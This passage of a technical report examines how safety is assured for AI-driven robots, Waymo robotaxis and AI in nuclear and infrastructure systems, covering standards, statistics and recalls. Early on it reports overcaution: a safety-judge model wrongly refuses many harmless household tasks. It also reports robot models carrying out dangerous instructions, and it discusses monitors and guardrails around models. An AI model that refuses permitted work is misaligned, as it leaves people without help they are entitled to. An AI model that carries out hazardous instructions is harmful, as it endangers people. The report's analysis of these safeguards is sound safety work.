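The result is partly due to the training, because all the demonstrations showed a robot completing its task and the models had no examples of refusing. They may still have had some of the relevant knowledge, since a separate vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text but does not control a robot, recognised many of the hazards when asked about them. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that training on movements may suppress such knowledge or fail to connect it to actions.

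They tried two kinds of protection. In one, a vision-language model acts as a judge. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and it can make the robot hold still before the critical moment. The team tested how well it told the twins apart:

| Risk | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
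| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge allowed the robot to throw away valuables. It had been prompted to check whether the next step could cause harm, and throwing away a ring doesn't injure anyone. An STPA team would have listed lost property as a loss at the start, and adding lost property to the prompt might help. A better prompt wouldn't solve the bleach problem if the bucket has no label, because neither the picture nor the instruction would show what the bucket contains.

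False alarms also matter. Suppose a household gives its robot 50 instructions a day, and one instruction a week is dangerous (both figures are invented). On average, the judge catches 77% of dangerous instructions and refuses 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would refuse about 35 harmless instructions a week and miss about 12 dangerous ones a year. The owners would see about 45 wrong refusals for each correct one, and many would probably switch the judge off.

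The other protection worked much better. Chen and colleagues generated examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to move and then returns to its resting position before doing harm. They mixed these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations. In simulation, π0 then completed 4% of dangerous tasks, down from 33%, and VLA-Adapter completed 1%, down from 22%. Their performance on safe tasks hardly changed.

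The team also tested π0 on a real robot arm, using a soft dummy in place of the baby and an unplugged power strip. They ran 100 trials of each of five dangerous instructions. Before the refusal training, the robot completed the dangerous task in 39.6% of trials and safe tasks in 46%. Afterwards, it completed the dangerous task in 2 of the 500 trials and safe tasks in 47.4%.

This is a large improvement, but the refusal examples appear to come from the same kinds of task as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in twins that were hard to tell apart, such as handing a baby a safe object and handing it a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can learn surface patterns instead of recognising danger. A robot that has learned not to push a fork into a socket might still pour bleach into descaler. A stricter test would leave one category, such as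 chemical hazards, out of the refusal training and measure how often the robot refuses instructions in that category.

### What the standards cover

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a complete system, assesses the risks of each application, such as fitting car doors with a particular arm and gripper. This method works regardless of what controls the arm, but only if someone can specify the application. The standard also excludes the risks of robots that move around, as ISO noted when it proposed a separate standard for self-balancing machines.

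That standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. According to ISO, it covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. A second part will cover integrating these robots into applications. The draft also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, including acids and bases, so it wouldn't cover the bleach and descaler even in a factory.

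A revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots in homes and businesses, is further along. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by mid-2026. The revision sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on the reliability of safety functions. The published scopes of these two drafts do not mention learned behaviour. ISO also has an early working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots.

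The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses learned behaviour. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This wording fits a model that keeps learning after it is sold better than one that is frozen. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples of AI that affects a machine's safety, including anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people. These systems guard against accidents, whereas the model that directs the robot to pour the bleach controls the task.

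The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the amendment, AI performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, so AI meant solely for automation or convenience does not. AI can also count as a safety component if its failure or malfunction could endanger people, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). But a lawyer could argue that a robot has not malfunctioned if it pours bleach exactly as instructed. The machine must also belong to a category on the regulation's list for outside assessment, and the UK government expects relatively few products to meet both conditions at present.

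General-purpose robots also do not clearly meet the European Union's legal definition of machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines machinery mainly as linked parts "joined together for a specific application". A robot sold to do whatever its owner asks has no obvious specific application, unless "general assistance" counts as one. The regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under certain EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so it may not cover some home robots.

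### Approved tasks or tested judgement

The hospital could avoid an open-ended list of hazards by letting its robot perform only tasks that somebody has assessed. The learned model would match the cleaner's words to an approved task, and a simple program would reject any task that hasn't been approved. Engineers could then analyse each task with the established methods, as integrators already do for industrial robots.

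The amount of work depends on how often the objects and places change. If the robot may put any of 30 objects in any of 10 places, there are 300 combinations, and a team that assesses 20 a day needs 15 days. Each new object adds 10 more combinations. A factory can manage this, but a family that buys new things every week probably can't. The list of approved tasks also has to specify the conditions. "Pour bleach into a bucket" isn't safe enough to approve, but "pour bleach into the empty sink in the cleaning room" might be.

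Engineers can also restrict movements instead of whole tasks. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a final layer to a robot model that enforces constraints written by experts, and reports consistently safe execution with little loss of performance. For example, a constraint could keep the bleach bottle upright except over the sink, even if the model has learned no chemistry. But according to the paper, writing all the necessary constraints can be demanding, and how to define safety generally across different robots, tasks and places remains an open research question.

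The alternative is to leave the tasks open and require evidence that the robot has good general judgement about danger. Employers do this with people. A hospital, for example, relies on training, supervision and common sense instead of listing every dangerous thing a cleaner could do. But a short test shows more about a person than about a model, because an adult who knows not to put a fork in a socket almost certainly knows not to throw away somebody's ring. HazardArena's judge caught every electrical hazard and missed every property hazard, so success in one category did not predict success in another. Evidence of general judgement would have to include separate results for each kind of danger and tests on dangers left out of the training. The tests would still omit some dangers that nobody had thought of.

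Even strong results of this kind would leave the robot without a separate safeguard. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that safety training inside a model cannot guarantee safe actions, because nothing outside the model stops it when it errs in an unfamiliar situation. A second model trained as a judge can also make mistakes, but it may make them in different cases from the first.

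For factories and hospitals, restricting the robot to assessed tasks is the better choice for now, since most of the work is repetitive and there is little evidence for general judgement. In homes, where a complete list of tasks is unrealistic, robots will need tested judgement as well as fixed limits on what they can reach and do. Some of those limits can be simple, such as keeping bleach in a cupboard the robot can't open, so that it can't pour the bleach into anything however its owner words the instruction.

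## Testing, field experience and software changes

Hazard tables, monitors and lists of approved tasks all depend on somebody thinking of a danger in advance. A company can also run the whole machine, record how often it hurts someone and compare that rate with what people will accept. This count includes harm from causes that nobody listed, but the method takes a long time, because serious accidents should be so rare that even a dangerous machine can run for a long while without one.

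### The rule of three

Suppose the linen cart meets n people and touches none of them. Its risk is not zero, but the clean record limits how high the risk can plausibly be. If the cart touches a fraction p of the people it meets, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a contact is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible p is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

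n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than one in 20. Statisticians therefore give 3/n as the upper limit with 95% confidence.

The hospital allowed the camera model to miss at most one person in 1,000. Showing that the model met this limit would take 3,000 encounters without a miss, or less than four months for a cart that meets 10,000 people a year. The limit for people lying on the floor was stricter, at one in 2,000, and would take 6,000 encounters without a miss. The cart meets only 200 such people a year, so that test would last 30 years.

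Aircraft designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing could not show that software meets targets this strict.

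Matching the death rate of human drivers is a more realistic target for testing, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliners fail. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

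### What earlier evidence can add

Before engineers test a machine, they have usually reviewed its design, simulated it and perhaps run an earlier version for years. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the test results, but the conclusion depends on the beliefs they start with. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this problem because engineers specify only one or two of those beliefs and assume the worst about everything else.

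For example, engineers might say that before testing they are confident, to a degree c, that the failure rate is no higher than some good rate g. They want to show that it is below a limit L. In the worst case, the machine either has exactly the rate g or is just over the limit. After n trials without a failure, their confidence that it is within the limit is:

c(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

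If assessors start out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, L, they need about 0.83/L failure-free trials to become 95% confident that it is below L, compared with 3/L under the simpler rule. For road deaths, that would be 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 300 million miles, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed. The 95% in these calculations is a degree of belief, whereas the simpler rule's 95% describes how often the method would mislead.

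Even with the 90% belief, testing to the aviation target is impractical because it would still take 830 million hours. The argument then depends mostly on the evidence for the 90%. For a learned driving system, that evidence would be largely simulation and the record of earlier versions, and critics can question both.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has enough mileage to test some of these claims. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers:

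| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a county. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

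Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer.

The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

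Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which works out at about three against an expected 58. By the standard method for rare events, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as small as 85% or as large as 99%, if the human figure is right. That is strong evidence that the cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes than the average driver. The count could rise, though, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

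Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% for each of the three cities where it had no serious crashes, but the rule of three gives quite different limits for them, again per million miles:

| City | Driverless miles | Highest plausible Waymo rate (3/n) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
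| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly better than the average driver on this measure. The Atlanta result provides almost no evidence of how they compare, because average human drivers would also have about a 15% chance of covering 8.6 million miles without a serious crash.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the mileage and crash lists behind them so that others can repeat the analysis. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged for themselves which crashes would have been serious enough to report to the police, and counted 64, or about 1.3 per million miles.

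### Deaths

Waymo's main comparison has no separate row for deaths. It counts them with serious injuries, so anywhere from none to three of the three crashes were fatal. Each death raises the mileage needed to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

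Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. That would be just short of the target if nobody had died, and far short of it if there had been one death. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, which is why Waymo advises against using national averages.

A large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, since most things that prevent serious crashes also prevent deaths. But this is an inference from injury data, and it would be wrong if the cars had a fault that seldom caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did.

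### A safety case and its auditors

Before releasing each version of its software, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough, using its safety framework and safety case rather than crash figures. It later uses the crash record to check both the framework and the safety case. This is the right order, because otherwise members of the public would have to be injured before anyone could judge the software.

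According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), monitoring after release should show whether the cars meet the measures managers used to approve them. In 2023 Waymo published its method for building a safety case. The method uses tables to set out the claims in ordinary language, and includes steps intended to reduce confirmation bias, which Leveson found to be a fault of safety cases generally.

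Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which a car can ask a human for information about an unusual situation. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistants work. They confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard for structuring them.

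The audit of the safety case covered Waymo's processes for making claims, finding evidence and managing the resulting case. Waymo doesn't say that the auditors checked whether the claims were true. Good processes make good claims more likely, and the Nimrod inquiry showed the harm that careless ones can do. But a firm can follow every step correctly and still release software with a dangerous flaw, as Waymo had done about two months before the announcement.

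### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for such a bus and then drove on while the arm was still extended. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event. The filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal regulator for vehicle safety.)

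Waymo's software has long included features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

Nothing had broken, and both features did roughly what their designers wanted. The danger came from combining them, as it did with the Mars lander's legs and software. An STPA table would list the result as an unsafe control action in which the car releases its brakes too soon while a bus is loading. A team could have written that row years before the August release and tested every new version against it.

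NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also dated 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, and drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report, but its staff considered it highly likely that there had been other incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

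Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

Before Waymo filed its recall, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied, whether it had corrected the software and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars, all of which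 already had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

### After the repair

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 23 (Education Week, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, published a preliminary account of one from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

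An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a clear morning and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

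Two months earlier, Waymo had written in its audit announcement that its car "does not rely solely" on what the remote assistant tells it. In Austin, the car had already stopped correctly and drove on only after the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant was meant to help in uncertain cases, but here the answer removed a protection, much as the camera model in NVIDIA's loading area can switch off a forklift's sensors.

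On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator is keeping the total confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

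The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period after the repair was longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those two months and 60 in the four months from mid-November to mid-March. The monthly number would have fallen from 20 to 15, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the cars were also driving more. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do this calculation with the real figures.

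The dangerous behaviour therefore continued after the repair, although the repair may have removed the fault that Waymo described. A team that replayed the September and October encounters with the new software might have seen the car stay stopped every time and correctly concluded that it had removed that fault. But the hazard, a car driving past a bus while children cross, had at least one other cause, which involved a remote assistant in another state. If a safety case claimed only that the car no longer moves off to avoid blocking a bus, the claim could be true and children would still be at risk. The safety case has to claim that the car doesn't pass a stopped bus, and its evidence has to cover the remote assistants as well as the software.

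In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Incident reports usually lack that count, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. NHTSA also asked for the "failure mode(s)" and "failure mechanism(s)", terms that suit a worn part better than a conflict between two features.

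Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In a 2026 recall of 3,871 cars, NHTSA said the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in November, despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then halted freeway driving elsewhere.

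Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two more recalls that month. One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

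Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes or the faulty bus behaviour, so neither problem appears in its crash statistics. The figures for human drivers used for comparison also exclude freeways. The 271 million miles are therefore good evidence about ordinary city driving, but weak evidence about hazards that would cause a crash only in circumstances that have not yet occurred, such as a child stepping out from behind the bus.

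### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. So many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer.

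According to that account, no component of the cars had failed. The cameras correctly detected that the lights were out, the software had a rule for dark lights, and asking for help was a sensible precaution for any one car. The failure was in the electricity supply, which is outside the cars, and it affected all of them at the same time.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 100 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send 40 a minute, and none has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 150, the queue grows by 50 questions every minute. After an hour, 3,000 questions are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. A real fleet would behave a little differently, because a stalled car doesn't keep asking new questions, but a queue would still form.

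The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. A thousand cars driving in different places usually come close enough to meeting that assumption, but not when they share a remote-assistance queue, a map or a software release. Waymo's cars could have passed thousands of dark traffic lights one at a time, over many years, without showing what would happen when a whole district lost power. An STPA control structure would have included the remote assistants, and an analyst could have asked what would happen if they answered too late.

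### What an update does to the evidence

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, and no car still runs the early ones. Adding up the miles treats all these versions as a single system. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, but that driving could not have revealed the danger that the August release introduced.

Counting each version separately is no better. The August release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, which at two million miles a week is roughly 14 million miles. If it had no serious crashes in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 14, or 0.21 per million miles, about the same as the human rate. To reach the same result for deaths, a single version would have to stay in service for more than two and a half years.

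In practice, a company has to argue that most of the old evidence still applies. The previous version's record then becomes the prior in the Bayesian calculation, and the strength of that prior depends on how sure engineers are that the update has made nothing worse. Engineers can't trace the effects of retraining the way they can trace the effects of a changed line of code, so they have to rely more on rerunning old tests, replaying recorded drives and releasing the software to a few cars at a time. Waymo, for example, spread the school-bus correction over 12 days.

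Corrections need the same kind of evidence. Suppose the faulty software had driven past one stopped bus in 500, and Waymo wanted to show that the new software did so less than once in 5,000. Its cars would have to meet 15,000 stopped buses without a violation. Only six days passed between the decision to release the correction and the first installation, so the "successful validation" mentioned in Waymo's filing presumably relied mainly on simulation and recorded drives. Such tests are good for checking a cause that engineers already understand, but they are less likely to reveal that a remote assistant will give the wrong answer.

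Releasing quickly was still right, because the old software was known to be dangerous. It is more useful to ask how soon the company would notice if the correction wasn't enough.

### Indicators in service

A safety performance indicator, the kind of field measurement that UL 4600 ties to a safety case, can be used to check a safety claim sooner than a crash count can. For the claim that the car doesn't pass a stopped school bus, the indicator would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass.

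Suppose the safety case allows one violation in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses every school day. The company should then expect one violation every two school weeks. If an update makes violations ten times as frequent, it should expect five a week. An alarm set to go off at three or more violations in a week would go off by chance about once in 70 school weeks if nothing had changed. After the tenfold rise, it would have an 88% chance of going off in the first week, whereas a count of injured children might not change all year.

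The bus case shows that monitoring can work, but that somebody has to recognise each violation. Waymo's monitoring caught an event within weeks of the release, and its engineers noticed the rising rate and found the cause in October. But if the car's software misclassifies a loading bus as not loading, a monitoring program that uses the same software may make the same mistake and count the violation as correct driving. The Austin district's cameras were valuable because they were mounted on the buses and didn't belong to Waymo.

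Somebody also has to decide in advance what to do when an indicator exceeds its limit. The safety case could include a rule that the cars stay off roads around schools at the start and end of the school day until engineers have explained why the indicator rose. Austin's school district asked for such a restriction. Without a rule like this, the company has to weigh the danger against lost business each time, while the cars keep driving.

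An indicator measures only what someone has thought to count. Broad indicators, such as all traffic violations or all requests for remote help, catch more unexpected problems than narrow ones but give less warning of any particular danger. In San Francisco, the number of requests waiting for a response would have been a useful indicator, but the cars were already in the junctions by the time it rose.

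### Who has to make the case

Regulators differ over whether a company must present its safety argument before its cars drive or defend their safety afterwards. The UN regulation on automated driving follows the tradition of having an authority approve each type of vehicle before sale. The manufacturer must present a safety case and show that it has a safety management system. The authority assesses both, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

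Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation in advance, and makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. It leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations. Under the Act, the government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's published comparison doesn't test this, because its figures for human drivers include careless and drunk ones. In tests before release, Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

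In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. These standards mostly concern equipment, so a car can meet all of them and still illegally pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall report cites no violated standard because the recall was for a defect. No federal rule required Waymo to show NHTSA a safety case before deploying its cars, although Waymo says it has long supported basing regulation on safety cases.

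Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, having certified that they met all applicable federal motor vehicle safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and technical data behind the certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Among other things, the agency is asking how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to such a car. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns compliance with the standards more than how well the software drives.

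American regulators can still demand evidence after something has gone wrong. California's freeway ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates" to the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has taken effective corrective action, which puts the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case would. Waymo may find it hard to meet that burden with field evidence. Its cars would have to encounter 3,000 closed construction zones without entering one to show that they enter fewer than one in a thousand, and the order also bars the company from testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways.

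## Infrastructure operators and the suppliers of their AI models

Waymo writes its own driving software, runs the cars and makes the safety case, so one company holds most of the evidence. The operator of a power station, water network or railway is more likely to buy a model from a supplier. The operator usually already has a safety case written for a system without AI, and has to show that the system is still safe with the model added, often without knowing how the supplier trained the model.

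### Layers and grades in a nuclear plant

Nuclear operators rely on defence in depth, which means putting several independent barriers and safety systems between a fault and a release of radiation, each in case the others fail. Operators also grade each safety function by how much depends on it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four grades. A function in the lowest grade may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and one in the highest no more than once in 10,000. Developers have to provide more evidence for higher grades.

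The fullest joint statement on how AI fits into this scheme is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The regulators stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. They sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people. The hardest case is AI that acts before anyone has time to check its output, such as an algorithm that controls or protects a reactor. Either that AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures. If the AI only helps to design or maintain a safety system, engineers have time to check its work, but an error they overlook could reach several reactors.

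The regulators also write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this is too strong, because testers can count how often a frozen model is wrong on a given mix of inputs. But to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure on inputs that resemble the plant's emergencies, and a well-run plant has very few recordings of those.

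Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains why other evidence doesn't easily fill the gap. British operators justify a computer-based safety system by showing that its developers worked to a high standard and by having independent assessors examine the result. Adelard finds both difficult for AI. Good practice in AI development is still changing, and following it doesn't remove faults stage by stage as it does in conventional software. Assessors can't assume that a model that answers two similar inputs correctly will be right about an input between them.

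The joint paper therefore suggests trusting the equipment around the AI, as engineers do with a runtime monitor. For example, a conventional limiter could keep a valve between 40% and 60% open whatever the model commands. This works only if every position and movement in that range is safe. The regulators add that the simplest suitable technology is usually best, which may mean not using AI at all.

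### Claiming no safety credit

An operator can go further and claim no safety credit for the AI, which means calculating the plant's risk as if the AI never helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has to shut down suddenly once a year. Its main shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, and a second system of a different design fails once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both systems fail on the same demand once in ten million years.

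The operator now adds a model that warns staff of faults early, and expects it to prevent nine in ten shutdowns. If the safety case took credit for the model, the figure would improve to once in 100 million years, but someone would have to prove that the model prevents nine in ten. Without that credit, the figure stays at once in ten million years. If that was already good enough, the model's reliability doesn't matter, as long as the model never makes things worse.

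That condition is easy to overlook. In an example from the joint paper, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbines and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbines then trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the safety systems have to act more often. If sudden shutdowns rose from one a year to three, the risk of both shutdown systems failing together would triple, to once in 3.3 million years, even though the AI has no safety role and the safety case takes no credit for it.

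An operator who claims no safety credit for the AI still has to show that it doesn't create extra demands on the safety systems. The operator can check this by counting shutdowns, which is much easier than counting accidents. This takes more than one year of data, though, because a plant that averages one shutdown a year will have three or more by chance in about one year in 12.

### Trials since 2024

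In April 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote that nobody had yet used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions in the country's civil nuclear industry. Since then, nuclear regulators have mainly carried out reviews and exercises. In October 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides. The review found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on software that reads and classifies reports of events at nuclear plants, a task far removed from controlling a reactor. An international project came closer to plant operations with a mock safety case for AI that monitors plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

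The most detailed exercise was a British regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator and companies worked through proposed technologies before anyone applied to use them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes seven months of work on mock safety arguments for real proposals from four nuclear operators. All the proposals used models that perform one task and stop learning before they enter service.

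One proposal would use two models to screen X-ray images of welds. The first separates images with defects from those without, and the second identifies which defects need action. A radiographer then checks every image with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the cleared images. The target is the industry's existing standard, a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. A model could meet it by finding all 29 defects in a test of 29, because a model that finds only 90% of defects would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

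This target still leaves many defects for other safeguards to catch. If 100 welds in a batch of 10,000 have actionable defects, a model that finds 90% of them clears ten bad welds. A radiographer who rechecks 5% of the cleared images would, on average, see one of these bad welds in every two batches. The developers also trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds, so their tests can't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. Images of defective welds are scarce too, because good factories produce few defects.

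The proposals for nuclear waste have stronger independent checks. In one, a model identifies items for sorting, and a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, measures their radioactivity. The model currently finds about 80% of the items, whereas the manual process, which also uses gamma checks, has sent nothing to the wrong waste stream. In another, a model estimates how runny sludge is from images of it dropping, and a qualified person decides how far to fill the storage container. The model's training data will probably come from a test rig, so the operator will have to show that real sludge behaves like the test materials.

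ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but this finding isn't an approval. ONR says the outcome will depend on the detailed designs, and a separate team would assess any real application.

### Advice for other infrastructure

Most water companies and electricity networks have no equivalent of ONR to work through a design with them. They do have voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes and devices such as pumps and valves.

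CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for infrastructure equipment. They want operators to limit AI's active control unless a person can intervene, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. This would make it harder for an attacker who took over the model to reach the plant's equipment.

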